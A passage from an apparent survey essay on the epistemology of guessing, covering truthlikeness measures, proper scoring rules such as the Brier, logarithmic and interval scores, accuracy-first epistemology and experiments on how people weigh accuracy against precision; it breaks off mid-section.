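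To explain how people choose J, they observe that guesses tend not to separate answers with similar probabilities. If Yale and Harvard each had a 40% chance and Stanford and NYU each had 10%, it would be strange to guess "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", because nothing favors Stanford over NYU. They propose that people tend to choose a J that makes one guess stand out. A guess's distinctiveness is its expected value divided by its closest rival's, using the J that makes this ratio largest. In the example, a J of about 5.06 gives "Yale or Harvard" a value of 1.80 and its closest rivals 1.35, for a distinctiveness of 1.33. The table shows how distinctiveness changes with the credences, listed in the order Yale, Harvard, Stanford, NYU.

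| Credences (%) | Yale | Yale or Harvard | Yale, Harvard or Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 30, 20, 12 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| 40, 35, 15, 10 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 40, 39, 11, 10 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

These numbers match the intuition that naming three schools gets stranger with each row. Dorst and Mandelkern treat distinctiveness as a tendency rather than a requirement, because if it were required, nobody could guess that a fair coin will land heads.

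The proposal changes what J means, though. J originally stood for how much a guesser cares about being specific, and this explained the guess. If people choose J to make one guess stand out, that guess's distinctiveness explains J instead, and we can infer little from J about what they value. Distinctiveness might then explain most of why people guess as they do. It also doesn't always determine a single value of J, because "Yale" is equally distinctive at every sufficiently high J.

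A theory that allows any J still rules out many guesses, including any that skips a likelier answer. But any one guess that satisfies the constraints is the best guess for some J, so none of these guesses counts as a mistake. Someone could reply "one of the four" to every question of this kind, which is the best guess when J is 1, or name a single favorite however weak the evidence. The formula makes stronger predictions only if J stays fixed across several questions, or if people rank guesses that are not the best. Dorst and Mandelkern use such rankings to explain a well-known error in judging probabilities.

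The theory leaves the value of J open, but the person asking the question can settle it by saying how much more a correct "Yale" would be worth to them than a correct "Yale or Harvard". If it would be worth twice as much, J^(1/4) is 2, so J is 16 and the best reply is "Yale". If it would be worth only one and a half times as much, J is about 5.06 and the best reply is "Yale or Harvard".

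## Credit for false answers that are close to the truth

The Berlin Wall fell on November 9, 1989. The answer "November 10, 1989" is wrong by a day, and "November 9, 1889" is wrong by a century. Dorst and Mandelkern would give neither answer any credit. Hempel and Levi would also score them alike, since each rules out every day but one. Yet a listener learns more from the answer that is off by a day than from the true answer "It fell some time in the last thousand years".

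Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is closeness to the whole truth about a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates it with the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. "Nine" is false but much closer to the truth than "nine billion". "Between seven and nine" is closer than "zero or more", although both are true. "Nine" is arguably closer than "not nine", which is true but leaves almost every number open.

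### Popper's definition and why it fails

Popper expected even the best scientific theories to turn out false. If all false theories were equally bad, replacing one with another could never be progress, so he needed a notion of closeness to the truth. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes him as wanting to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity may not be true but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

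In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper tried to define closeness to the truth using only truth and logical consequence. A theory's truth content is the set of true statements that follow from it, and its falsity content is the set of false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A's truth content includes all of B's, B's falsity content includes all of A's, and the theories differ in at least one of the two contents.

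Comparing theories by the truths and falsehoods they imply works when the theories are true. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, "hot and rainy" is closer to the truth than "hot", because it implies more truths and neither claim implies anything false.

It fails completely for false theories. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, give a short version of the proof. Let A and B be false theories, and let f be any falsehood that A implies. There are two ways in which A might do better than B:

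- A implies a truth, a, that B does not. Then A also implies "a and f", which is false. B doesn't imply "a and f", because it would then imply a. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
- B implies a falsehood, g, that A does not. Then B also implies "if f, then g", which logicians count as true because f is false. A doesn't imply this conditional, because A implies f and would then imply g too. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

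Either advantage therefore brings a disadvantage that Popper's definition forbids. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The claim "hot, rainy and still" makes one mistake, and "hot, dry and still" makes two. The first claim has the extra true consequence "rainy", but it also has the extra false consequence "rainy and still". The second has the extra false consequence "dry", but also the extra true consequence "if it is still, it is dry".

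The mistake seems to be counting such artificial combinations, so some philosophers count only relevant consequences. The simplest list would include "hot", "rainy", "windy" and their negations. But "hot or rainy" implies none of these, so it would score no higher than a tautology. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner also count consequences that join the basic claims with "or". Their ranking puts "hot and dry" above "cold and dry", as it should, but it still puts every false claim below a tautology unless they add numerical weights.

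### Improving a false theory by adding falsehoods

If theories are compared by their truth content alone, ignoring falsity content, as Popper was tempted to do, a false theory always comes out closer to the truth when it says more, whatever it adds. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than the false claim "There are nine planets". Critics call this the child's play objection, since anyone who knew that a theory was false could improve it by adding any claim.

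Levi's utility also credits false answers for their content, so a false answer gets better as it says more. This is less of a problem for Levi, because he was measuring the value of information, not closeness to the truth. Under Hempel's utility, a false answer always gets worse as it says more. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, "hot, rainy and still" therefore counts as a worse description than "still", even though the two added details are correct.

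Any rule based only on truth and content has this problem. "Ten planets" and "ten billion planets" are both false and about equally informative, so such a rule has to score them alike. To tell them apart, we need to know how far each possibility is from the actual one.

### Measuring distance

Tichý proposed measuring the distance between two possibilities by counting the features on which they differ. The three weather features give eight possibilities. If the truth is "hot, rainy and windy", then "hot, rainy and still" has a distance of 1 and "cold, dry and still" has a distance of 3. Dividing the distance by three gives the share of a complete description that is false, which *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (2025) uses as a measure of inaccuracy.

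Most answers leave several possibilities open, so the distances of those possibilities from the truth have to be combined. Tichý and Graham Oddie take the average. "Hot" leaves open four possibilities, at distances of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so its average distance is 1.

Niiniluoto, in *Belief Revision and Truthlikeness*, combines two quantities. One is the distance of the nearest possibility the answer allows, which is zero for any true answer. The other is the total distance of all the possibilities it allows, as a share of the total for all possibilities. This second part penalizes an answer for leaving remote possibilities open. With weights γ and γ′, the distance of an answer A is:

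γ × nearest distance + γ′ × (total distance within A ÷ total distance of all possibilities)

Here the nearest distance is also a fraction of the largest possible distance. "Hot, rainy and still" gets one of the three features wrong, so its nearest distance is 1/3. The eight possibilities have 12 wrong features in total, so this answer's share is 1/12. With both weights at one half, its distance from the truth is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/12, or about 0.21. The table gives both measures for several answers, and lower numbers are better.

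| Answer | True? | Possibilities left open | Average distance | Niiniluoto's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Hot | Yes | 4 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Hot, rainy and still | No | 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Hot, rainy or windy | Yes | 7 | 1.29 | 0.38 |
| Hot or not hot | Yes | 8 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold | No | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 1 | 3.00 | 0.63 |

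(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but the distances give 1 and 2.)

On both measures, the precise near miss "hot, rainy and still" scores higher than the tautology "hot or not hot" and the coarse truth "hot, rainy or windy", which excludes only one possibility. The near miss ties with "hot" on average distance and scores slightly lower on Niiniluoto's measure with equal weights. If the weights add up to 1 and γ′ is above 4/7, the near miss scores higher. Whether a precise falsehood is better than a moderately informative truth therefore depends on how much one values precision, as it did for Levi's q and Dorst and Mandelkern's J.

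Both measures also avoid the child's play objection. "Still" has an average distance of 2 from the truth. Adding "hot and rainy" lowers it to 1, and adding "cold and dry" raises it to 3. Even adding a truth can make a false claim worse. Someone who believes there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then learns there are more than 7, will conclude there are 100.

On the average measure, a true answer can get worse by ruling out more possibilities, which never happens on Niiniluoto's measure. For example, "Either hot, rainy and windy, or else cold and dry" is true and rules out five possibilities, but its average distance from the truth is 1.67, which is worse than a tautology's.

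Defenders of averaging reply that some stronger truths really are further from the truth. "Between 10 and 20 planets" seems closer than "19 or 20", and adding "or 8" to both makes them true without obviously reversing their order. Averaging preserves that order, with distances of 6.4 and 7.7. But dropping 19 from the second answer lowers its average to 6, so "8 or 20" comes out closer than "8, or between 10 and 20", even though its only wrong number is the one furthest from 8.

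### Choosing an answer when the truth is unknown

We can calculate these distances only if we know the truth. Niiniluoto proposed in 1977 that when we don't, we can use expected truthlikeness. To find it for an answer, we work out how truthlike that answer would be if each complete answer were the true one, then average these values, weighting each by the probability of that complete answer (Niiniluoto 2021, *Approaching probabilistic laws*). We can then choose the answer with the highest expected truthlikeness or, equivalently, the lowest expected distance.

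Suppose a historian knows that a letter dates from May 1, 4, 5 or 6, with a probability of 40% for May 1 and 20% for each of the other days. An answer's distance from the truth is the number of days by which it is off, averaged over the days it leaves open.

| Answer | Probability | Expected distance (days) |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | 40% | 2.40 |
| May 4 | 20% | 1.80 |
| May 5 | 20% | 2.00 |
| May 6 | 20% | 2.60 |
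| May 4, 5 or 6 | 60% | 2.13 |
| One of the four days | 100% | 2.20 |

The best answer is "May 4", although "May 1" is twice as probable and "one of the four days" is certain. Niiniluoto's measure with equal weights also ranks "May 4" first. Choosing "May 4" breaks Dorst and Mandelkern's filtering constraint, which forbids a guess from including one answer while leaving out a more probable one. "May 4" is a sensible estimate if the historian is arranging letters in rough order, but "May 1" is the better choice if an archive keeps one folder for each day and the historian may open only one.

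Under averaging, the expected distance of "May 4, 5 or 6" is the average of the expected distances for the three days, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The same is true of any answer that joins complete answers with "or", so a complete answer is always among the best, however weak the evidence. The empty answer no longer has an advantage, but there is also never an advantage in suspending judgment, even in part.

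Niiniluoto's measure can favor coarse answers, because allowing more possibilities makes it likelier that the nearest one is close to the truth. If every wrong school counts as equally far from the right one, the answer with the lowest expected distance is the one Levi's rule selects for some q. Giving equal weight to the nearest distance and the total distance corresponds to a q of 1, and giving less weight to the total distance is equivalent to lowering q. With equal weights, Latif's answer "Yale or Harvard" has an expected distance of 0.38, compared with 0.41 for "Yale" and 0.50 for "one of the four". Niiniluoto's measure therefore differs from Levi's rule in that it can treat some errors as smaller than others.

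Maximizing expected truthlikeness can lead us to choose an answer that we know is false. Suppose a reliable forecaster tells us that exactly two of the three weather features will be present, and each pair is equally likely. "Hot, rainy and windy" is certainly false, but it will be wrong about just one feature, so its expected distance is 1. "Hot, rainy and still" has a one-third chance of being exactly right and a two-thirds chance of being wrong about two features, so its expected distance is 1.33. Under the average measure, the known falsehood is the best answer. Under Niiniluoto's measure with equal weights, the best answer is "exactly two of the three", which is true, but the falsehood becomes the best answer once γ′ is above 4/7.

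The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* accepts that a known falsehood, such as "there are seven planets", can be closer to the truth than some known truths. That is reasonable for ranking answers, but a rule for accepting them would have to exclude known falsehoods separately, because nobody should believe a claim they know to be false.

### Minnesotan and arizonan weather

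Miller's best-known objection to distance measures is that they depend on which features we count. He called weather "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. We can describe any weather by saying whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The truth, "hot, rainy and windy", becomes "hot, minnesotan and arizonan". "Cold, rainy and windy" becomes "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan", which is wrong about all three features.

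| Answer | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

The new features reverse the ranking, but they don't change an answer's content, because both vocabularies describe the same eight possibilities and each answer rules out as many as before. We also can't dismiss the new features as logically more complicated, because someone who started with them could define "rainy" as "both hot and minnesotan, or neither".

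One reply is that some features are more fundamental in nature, and that science can discover which. But until it does, we may be unable to estimate truthlikeness. If hot, rainy and windy are the right features, learning that it is rainy shows that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", whatever the rest of the weather is like, but it doesn't show this if Miller's features are the right ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests assigning probabilities to the rival lists of features, if we can find evidence about which features are fundamental.

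Tichý denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. On this view, a possibility's identity depends partly on how close it is to others, and Miller's features change which possibilities are close together. This removes the contradiction, but it has the serious drawback of leaving no common standard for comparing forecasters who use different vocabularies. Two groups could make corresponding predictions about the same weather, and one could be close to the truth in its own vocabulary while the other is far from the truth in its own.

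Niiniluoto defines the target as the most informative truth in a chosen language, and lets the choice of language depend on the problem. This seems adequate for judging answers to a particular question. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella wants to know whether it will be rainy, not whether it will be minnesotan. But a target that depends on the problem offers less support for Popper's hope of showing that science as a whole is getting closer to the truth.

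### Which errors are small?

Even when the correct answer is a single number, there may be more than one way to measure how close a false answer is to it, as examples in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) show. If Bob received $8, "$4" is closer than "$16" in dollars, but both are off by a factor of two. If there are 90 legs in a house where everyone has two, "94" may be a better answer than "91", which would require someone to have an odd number of legs. Romania's national day commemorates an event from 1918. As a guess at the year, "1929" is closer than "1859", but Wallachia and Moldavia united in 1859, so "1859" may show more knowledge of Romanian history.

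Mărginean concludes that no single formula fits all these judgments and proposes choosing how to weight errors separately for each question, once the truth is known. This is flexible, but someone could then choose weights that favor an answer they already like. Agreeing beforehand on how the weights will depend on the truth would be safer.

A similar choice arises in grading an answer that makes several claims, because the score can depend on how the answer is divided into claims. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, grades each claim by its accuracy and averages the grades. Suppose measurements put two electrical resistances at 100 and 200 ohms, and a description gives them as 90 and 240. The errors are 10% and 20%, so the claims score 0.9 and 0.8 and average 0.85. But "240 ohms" is equivalent to "at least 240 ohms" and "at most 240 ohms" together. Graded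 separately, these score 0.8 and 1, which raises the description's average to 0.90 even though its meaning hasn't changed. Romero therefore requires a fixed list of basic claims before any comparison and gives no score if the list allows two ways of dividing up the same description.

Averaging also lets accurate but irrelevant claims raise the score of a bad answer. In another of Romero's examples, someone predicts a resistance of 10 ohms when the measured value is 100, and the prediction scores 0.1. Adding nine correct claims about marks on the device that holds the specimen raises the average to 0.91. If the irrelevant claims get zero weight, the score returns to 0.1.

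Even with relevance weights, people can score higher by saying less. "Hot" would score 1 on this method and "hot, rainy and still" only 0.67, because the average includes only the claims someone has made. Romero does not offer the score as a measure of closeness to the whole truth. When he compares rival descriptions of the two resistances, he has both cover the same quantities so that neither benefits from an omission.

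## Scoring degrees of belief instead of claims

Someone who answers "Yale" leaves out how confident they are and how likely they think Harvard is. They could report their credences instead: 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. A score for credences can reward confidence in the right answer and penalize confidence in a wrong one, without making anyone choose a single claim.

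The philosophers James M. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have used such scores to build a theory of rational belief called accuracy-first epistemology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its central thesis is that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value. Credences are better the closer they come to the ideal of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. Unlike Hempel and Levi, Joyce and Pettigrew give content no value of its own.

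### The Brier score

The most popular measure of closeness comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier described it in 1950. For each school, we take the gap between the credence and the truth (1 for the school Latif chooses, 0 for the others) and square it. The Brier score is the sum of these squares, so a lower score is better. If Latif goes to Yale, the credences above have a Brier score of 0.62² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.12², or 0.529.

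The table compares four reports, with credences listed in the order Yale, Harvard, Stanford, NYU. The last column weights each possible loss by the honest credences.

| Report (%) | Loss if Yale | If Harvard | If Stanford | If NYU | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 38, 30, 20, 12 | 0.529 | 0.689 | 0.889 | 1.049 | 0.711 |
| Flat: 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
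| Exaggerated: 60, 25, 10, 5 | 0.235 | 0.935 | 1.235 | 1.335 | 0.777 |
| Certain: 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.240 |

The honest report has the lowest expected loss, and a little algebra shows why. If someone's credence in a claim is p and they report x, their expected loss on that claim is:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when x equals p. Any other report raises the expected loss in proportion to the square of its distance from p. Reporting equal credences adds 0.039 to the expected loss about Latif, and reporting certainty in Yale adds 0.529. Under the Brier score, people therefore expect to do worse if they claim to know either less or more than they do. This is true only on average, since reporting equal credences would score better than reporting honestly if Latif went to Stanford.

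Under the Brier score, someone who has no idea should report 25% for each school. Under Hempel's utility, they should rule out one school at random, but reporting 0% for that school and one third for each of the others would raise their expected Brier loss from 0.75 to 0.83. They can still expect to lower their loss by learning more. Someone who has seen Latif's lease in New Haven and has credences of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has an expected loss of 0.059. Information is therefore valuable in this theory because it makes credences more accurate.

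All this depends on asking for a credence in each school. If the only claim scored were "one of the four", everyone could report 100% and have no loss, so the person being scored must not be allowed to choose the claims.

### Why the score should be proper

A scoring rule is proper if people always expect to do at least as well by reporting their own credences as by reporting any others. It is strictly proper if they expect to do worse with any others. The Brier score is strictly proper, but some equally natural measures are not.

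Suppose we add up the gaps without squaring them. The honest report about Latif then has an expected loss of 1.42, while certainty in Yale has an expected loss of only 1.24. Giving all four schools a credence of zero does better still, with a loss of exactly 1 wherever he goes. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) makes the same point with an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone who is certain that the drawn ball will be none of these colors scores better than someone who gives each color one third. Even taking the square root of the Brier score makes it improper.

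Under the Brier score, zero credence in every school always does worse than the flat report, with a loss of 1 rather than 0.75. This follows from a general theorem about continuous, strictly proper scores: for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are some that obey them and do better however things turn out. Joyce used a result of this kind to argue that rational credences obey those laws.

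Another strictly proper score, the logarithmic score, sets the loss at −log₂ of the credence in the true answer. This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf, with credences as the weights. The honest report about Latif has an expected loss of 1.88 bits, and the flat report has 2. Reporting certainty in Yale has an infinite expected loss, because the loss is infinite if the true answer was given zero credence. All strictly proper scores give the honest report the lowest expected loss, but they differ in how much worse they rate other reports.

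Levinstein finds it hard to see why closeness to the truth alone should require a proper score, since the simple gap is one of the most common measures of distance and is improper. Joyce argues that any credences that obey the laws of probability would be the only rational ones to have given some evidence. An improper score would recommend, or at least allow, abandoning those credences without new evidence. Alan Hájek has criticized this argument.

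Levinstein's own defense is practical. Someone with a 30% credence in rain may later use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive instead of walk, or accept a bet. We can value the credence by averaging the losses from the decisions it might lead to. Under some natural assumptions this average is a proper score, and which one depends on the decisions the person expects to face. Anyone who collects other people's credences has a simpler reason to use a proper score, which is to encourage honest reports. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how such scores became established during the 1970s for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

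### Scoring a numerical range

The Brier score doesn't account for how close a wrong answer is to the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Graham Oddie about the flag of Suriname, which has one star. One person has a credence of 50% in two stars and 50% in three, and another is certain of two. The first person has the lower Brier loss, 1.5 compared with 2, although Oddie thinks the second is closer to the truth.

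A different choice of claims can reverse this ranking. Suppose we score the credences in "at most one star" and "at most two stars", which are both true. Both people give "at most one star" no chance. The first person gives "at most two stars" a 50% chance, while the second is certain of it. The first person's loss is now 1.25 and the second's is 1.

For numerical answers, people often prefer to give a range, such as "between 1880 and 1900". The interval score is a proper score for such ranges. The scorer first chooses α, the probability that the range should leave outside, half of it at each end. For a range from l to u, the score is:

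(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true number)

The distance is zero if the range contains the true number. Lower scores are better. With α at 0.2, people should give ranges they are 80% sure of, and each year by which they miss adds 10 points to the score. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, so four answers about its opening year would score as follows.

| Range | Width | Missed by | Score |
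|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 to 2000 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 1880 to 1900 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1885 to 1888 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| 1870 to 1875 | 5 | 14 | 145 |

The nearly empty answer does worst, even though it is true. The narrow range that misses by a year does better than the true twenty-year range. If the scorer had asked for 98% ranges, each year missed would add a 100-point penalty, and the narrow range would score 103, worse than the twenty-year range.

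Moving the upper end of the range one year later always adds one penalty point, but it removes 2/α points if the true year is later still. The move therefore improves the expected score as long as the probability of a later year is above α/2. The same is true of moving the lower end one year earlier. Suppose a historian knows only that a letter dates from the nineteenth century, with every year equally likely. At an α of 0.2, the best range is 1810 to 1890, with an expected score of 90. Naming the whole century scores 100, and naming 1850 alone has an expected score of 250.

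The formula can be read as a trade-off between content and error, in which wider ranges are penalized for saying less. It is also the sum of two proper scores, one for each end of the range. For each end, a person expects the best score by placing it where they think there is a probability of α/2 that the true number lies beyond it. The same formula can therefore suit someone who values informativeness for its own sake and someone who cares only about accuracy.

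### When to believe outright

For outright beliefs, accuracy-first philosophers use the reward R for a true belief and the penalty W for a false one. Believing a claim with probability p has a higher expected value than suspending judgment when pR is greater than (1 − p)W, or:

p > W/(R + W)

If W is four times R, the threshold is 80%, so "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" passes and "Yale or Harvard" does not. The formula does not depend on how much the claim rules out.

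Giving more weight to important claims doesn't change this. Suppose a true belief about fundamental physics scores 10 and a false one scores −20, while a true belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park scores 1 and a false one scores −2. The probability threshold for belief is two thirds in both cases, because importance cancels out just as content did for Hempel.

The threshold also leads to the lottery paradox. Someone with R at 1 and W at 4 should believe of each ticket in a fair six-ticket lottery that it will lose. Five of these beliefs will be true and one false, so the person is certain to gain 1 point, which is better than suspending judgment. Hempel required accepted claims to be consistent, but a theory that scores beliefs only as true or false gives no general reason to require this.

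### Trivial truths

If every true belief earns R, a trivial truth is worth as much as a deep one. An unweighted Brier score has the same problem, because it gives equally accurate credences the same score, whatever they are about. Many philosophers have concluded that truth cannot be the only aim of inquiry. Treanor (2012) quotes several in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*. William Alston observes that if we only wanted more truths, we could not do better than to memorize telephone directories. Michael DePaul compares the true beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and passing thoughts. He suspects most people would consider the first set better.

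Alvin Goldman defended the view that truth is the fundamental epistemic value, which he called veritism. He limits the comparison to questions that interest someone. Grimm (2008) quotes him as tracing our interest in information to curiosity and practical concerns. On this approach, memorizing a telephone directory has little value because hardly anyone wants to know its contents. Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, also denies that veritists must value all truths equally.

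Goldman measures success by a person's credence in the true answer. This is not a proper score, because the honest credences about Latif have an expected score of 0.29, while certainty in Yale has an expected score of 0.38. Goldman wanted to compare ways of investigating a question, such as looking for oneself or asking a friend, so this is not necessarily a problem for that purpose. But his measure would encourage people to exaggerate if they had to report their credences.

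Accuracy-first philosophers can instead weight each claim by its importance and add up the weighted scores. The score remains proper as long as the weights are fixed beforehand. Levinstein points out that importance can also depend on how things turn out. Facts about a stranger's well-being matter far more to someone who later falls in love with that stranger. If the weights vary in this way, the score is no longer strictly proper.

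Treanor rejects the objection because it assumes that every true sentence contains the same amount of truth, which he finds implausible. Someone who knows that Affan has a daughter and a son knows more truth than someone who knows only that he has a daughter, although each could state what they know in one sentence. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs. An inquirer who wants only truth should prefer learning how stars form to learning the distance between two grains of sand, if the first contains more truth.

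This shows that the objection is incomplete, but Treanor offers no measure to replace counting. Existing measures may not favor the deep truths. For example, if all ten-digit telephone numbers are equally likely, each contains about 33 bits, so a directory contains a great deal of information.

### Accuracy about more questions

Informativeness might still just be accuracy about many questions at once. Suppose we score a person's beliefs in all fifteen possible answers about Latif, and they must believe whatever follows from the answer they accept. Someone who accepts "Yale" must then believe all eight answers that include Yale. Accepting "Yale or Harvard" commits them to four answers, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" to two, and "one of the four" only to itself.

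If the accepted answer is true, all the beliefs that follow from it are true, but if it is false, exactly half of them are false. For example, if Latif goes to Harvard, "Yale" is false, but "Yale or Harvard", which follows from it, is true. The table gives the expected totals when R is 1, with the best in each column in bold.

| Accepted answer | Beliefs | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
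| One of the four | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 2 | 1.76 | 1.64 | **1.40** |
| Yale or Harvard | 4 | 2.72 | **2.08** | 0.80 |
| Yale | 8 | **3.04** | 0.56 | −4.40 |

The best answer becomes more specific as the penalty for error falls, even without an added reward for content. Lowering the penalty works like raising boldness in Levi's theory.

The result depends on requiring people to believe what follows from their answer. If they could believe each of the fifteen answers separately, the threshold would apply again. With W at 1, they would do best to believe the seven answers that are more than 50% likely, for an expected total of 3.52. But these include "Yale or Harvard", "Yale or Stanford" and "not Yale", which cannot all be true.

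The totals also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we split "Yale" into living on campus and living elsewhere, accepting "Harvard" brings sixteen beliefs and accepting "Yale" brings only eight. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor argues more generally against measuring truth by counting truths. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains more truth than a tourist pamphlet about a Scottish castle, so it leaves out less. But each leaves out infinitely many truths, most plausibly the same infinite number, so counting can't show which leaves out more.

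Once someone has chosen a question and its possible answers, accuracy can largely replace a separate value for content, but it can't determine which questions deserve attention. Veritists can treat that choice as deciding where to look for truth, while their opponents see it as evidence of a value other than truth. The disagreement matters less when the question has already been chosen and only the answers are being scored.

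### Boldness and credences

For outright beliefs, the threshold depends on how a person balances James's two aims, gaining truth and avoiding error. The philosopher Thomas Kelly points out that two people with the same evidence can therefore reasonably believe different things. Suppose an urn contains seven purple balls and three green ones. A person with a threshold of 60% should believe that a randomly drawn ball will be purple, while a person with a threshold of 80% should suspend judgment.

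Kelly thought the same might apply to credences. In Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, two people agree that the evidence favors the Democrat in an election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 70% that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 60%. Horowitz shows that if the evidence makes a Democratic win 70% likely, a credence of 70% has the best expected score under every strictly proper score. The two people's attitudes to error therefore don't explain why their credences differ, though they may have started with different credences before they saw the evidence.

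These attitudes matter only if the best credence is unavailable. Suppose an evil scientist is about to change someone's credence from 70% to either 60% or 80% and lets them choose which. The two options are equally good by the Brier score, but 60% is slightly better by the logarithmic score. Horowitz doubts that such cases help James much, since people who disagree about elections don't ordinarily face this restriction.

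Improper scores would let boldness affect credences directly, but they have a serious drawback. For example, a score that adds up the absolute gaps between credence and truth value for a claim and its negation pushes any credence above 50% to certainty. A person who followed that score would become certain of a guess even if they knew that more evidence would arrive in an hour.

In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) accepts Horowitz's argument and looks for boldness in how people choose their credences before they have any evidence. They have no probabilities to calculate with then, so they can't maximize expected accuracy. Pettigrew's earlier essay, *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, suggests that they weigh the best and worst possible outcomes instead. In Latif's case, using the Brier score, a person who considers only the worst outcome will start with 25%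 for each school. A person who gives the best and worst outcomes equal weight will start with 50% for one school and about 17% for each of the others. Pettigrew's 2021 theory uses a more general version of this rule. Everyone then updates on the evidence in the same way, but people who started with different credences can still disagree.

This gives James's two aims some influence over credences. But the bolder person has to favor one of the four schools with no evidence for it, and any of the others would do equally well. Someone who thinks credences should reflect only the evidence will find this as odd as naming a school at random.

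### Accuracy as guessing well

In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) tries to explain accuracy without choosing a numerical score. On her theory, a person's credences are accurate to the extent that they lead to true guesses when the person has to choose between two claims and cares only about choosing a true one. The person guesses whichever claim they find more probable. A guess counts for or against the accuracy of their credences only if exactly one of the claims is true.

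Suppose it is raining, and Susan's credence in rain is 80% while Matthew's is 60%. If they must choose between "rain" and "no rain", both guess correctly. We need other questions to tell them apart. If the choice is between "rain" and "this coin will land heads", and the coin has a 70% chance of heads, Susan guesses rain and Matthew guesses heads. Susan is right however the coin lands, but Matthew is wrong if it lands tails.

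Gabrielle Kerbel has shown that averaging over many such coins produces a strictly proper score. If every chance of heads from 0 to 100% is equally common among the coins, and we count every guess, a person with a credence of x in rain guesses truly this often when it is raining:

1 − (1 − x)²/2

When it is raining, Susan scores 98% and Matthew 92%. When it isn't, they score 18% and 32%. Apart from a constant, the formula is the total minus half the Brier loss, so counting true guesses yields a proper score in this case.

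Horowitz prefers to avoid such averages where possible, but without them the theory supports fewer conclusions. A very lucky person could have a higher credence in every truth than in any falsehood, yet be certain of nothing. They would make the same guesses as someone who knows everything, so comparing their guesses can't show that the one who knows everything is more accurate. Horowitz responds by considering a credence apart from the person who has it. An 80% credence in a truth never leads to fewer true guesses than a 60% credence when both are paired with the same credence in a falsehood, and for some credences in the falsehood it leads to more.

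She deliberately sets informativeness aside, including Dorst and Mandelkern's law school example. Her theory can still reward an informed person. If Latif goes to Yale, someone with the honest credences correctly chooses Yale over each of the other schools, while someone with 25% for each has no reason to prefer it. But between "Yale" and "one of the four", "one of the four" is always the better choice under her theory because it is more probable. The choice only counts when Latif has gone to a different school, in which case "Yale" is false.

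## How people weigh accuracy against precision

In one experiment, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. One estimate was 140 to 150, and the other was 50 to 300. The correct number was 159, so only the second estimate was right, but 90% of people thought the first was better. Experiments like this one show what other people prefer, whereas philosophers have mostly tested theories of guessing against their own sense of which answers sound good.

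### Judging ranges when the truth is known

The UN question comes from *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), which reports three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. The samples were small, with 30 people in the study that included the UN question and 20 in a preliminary experiment. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) includes an early version of the task. Participants imagined being a senator who asks two aides for quick estimates, later learns the truth, and decides which aide to consult in future, so they were judging the aides' knowledge as well as the estimates.

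Yaniv and Foster explained the preferences with a formula that adds a charge for error to a charge for width. If t is the true number, m the middle of the range and w its width, the total charge is:

|t − m|/w + α log(w)

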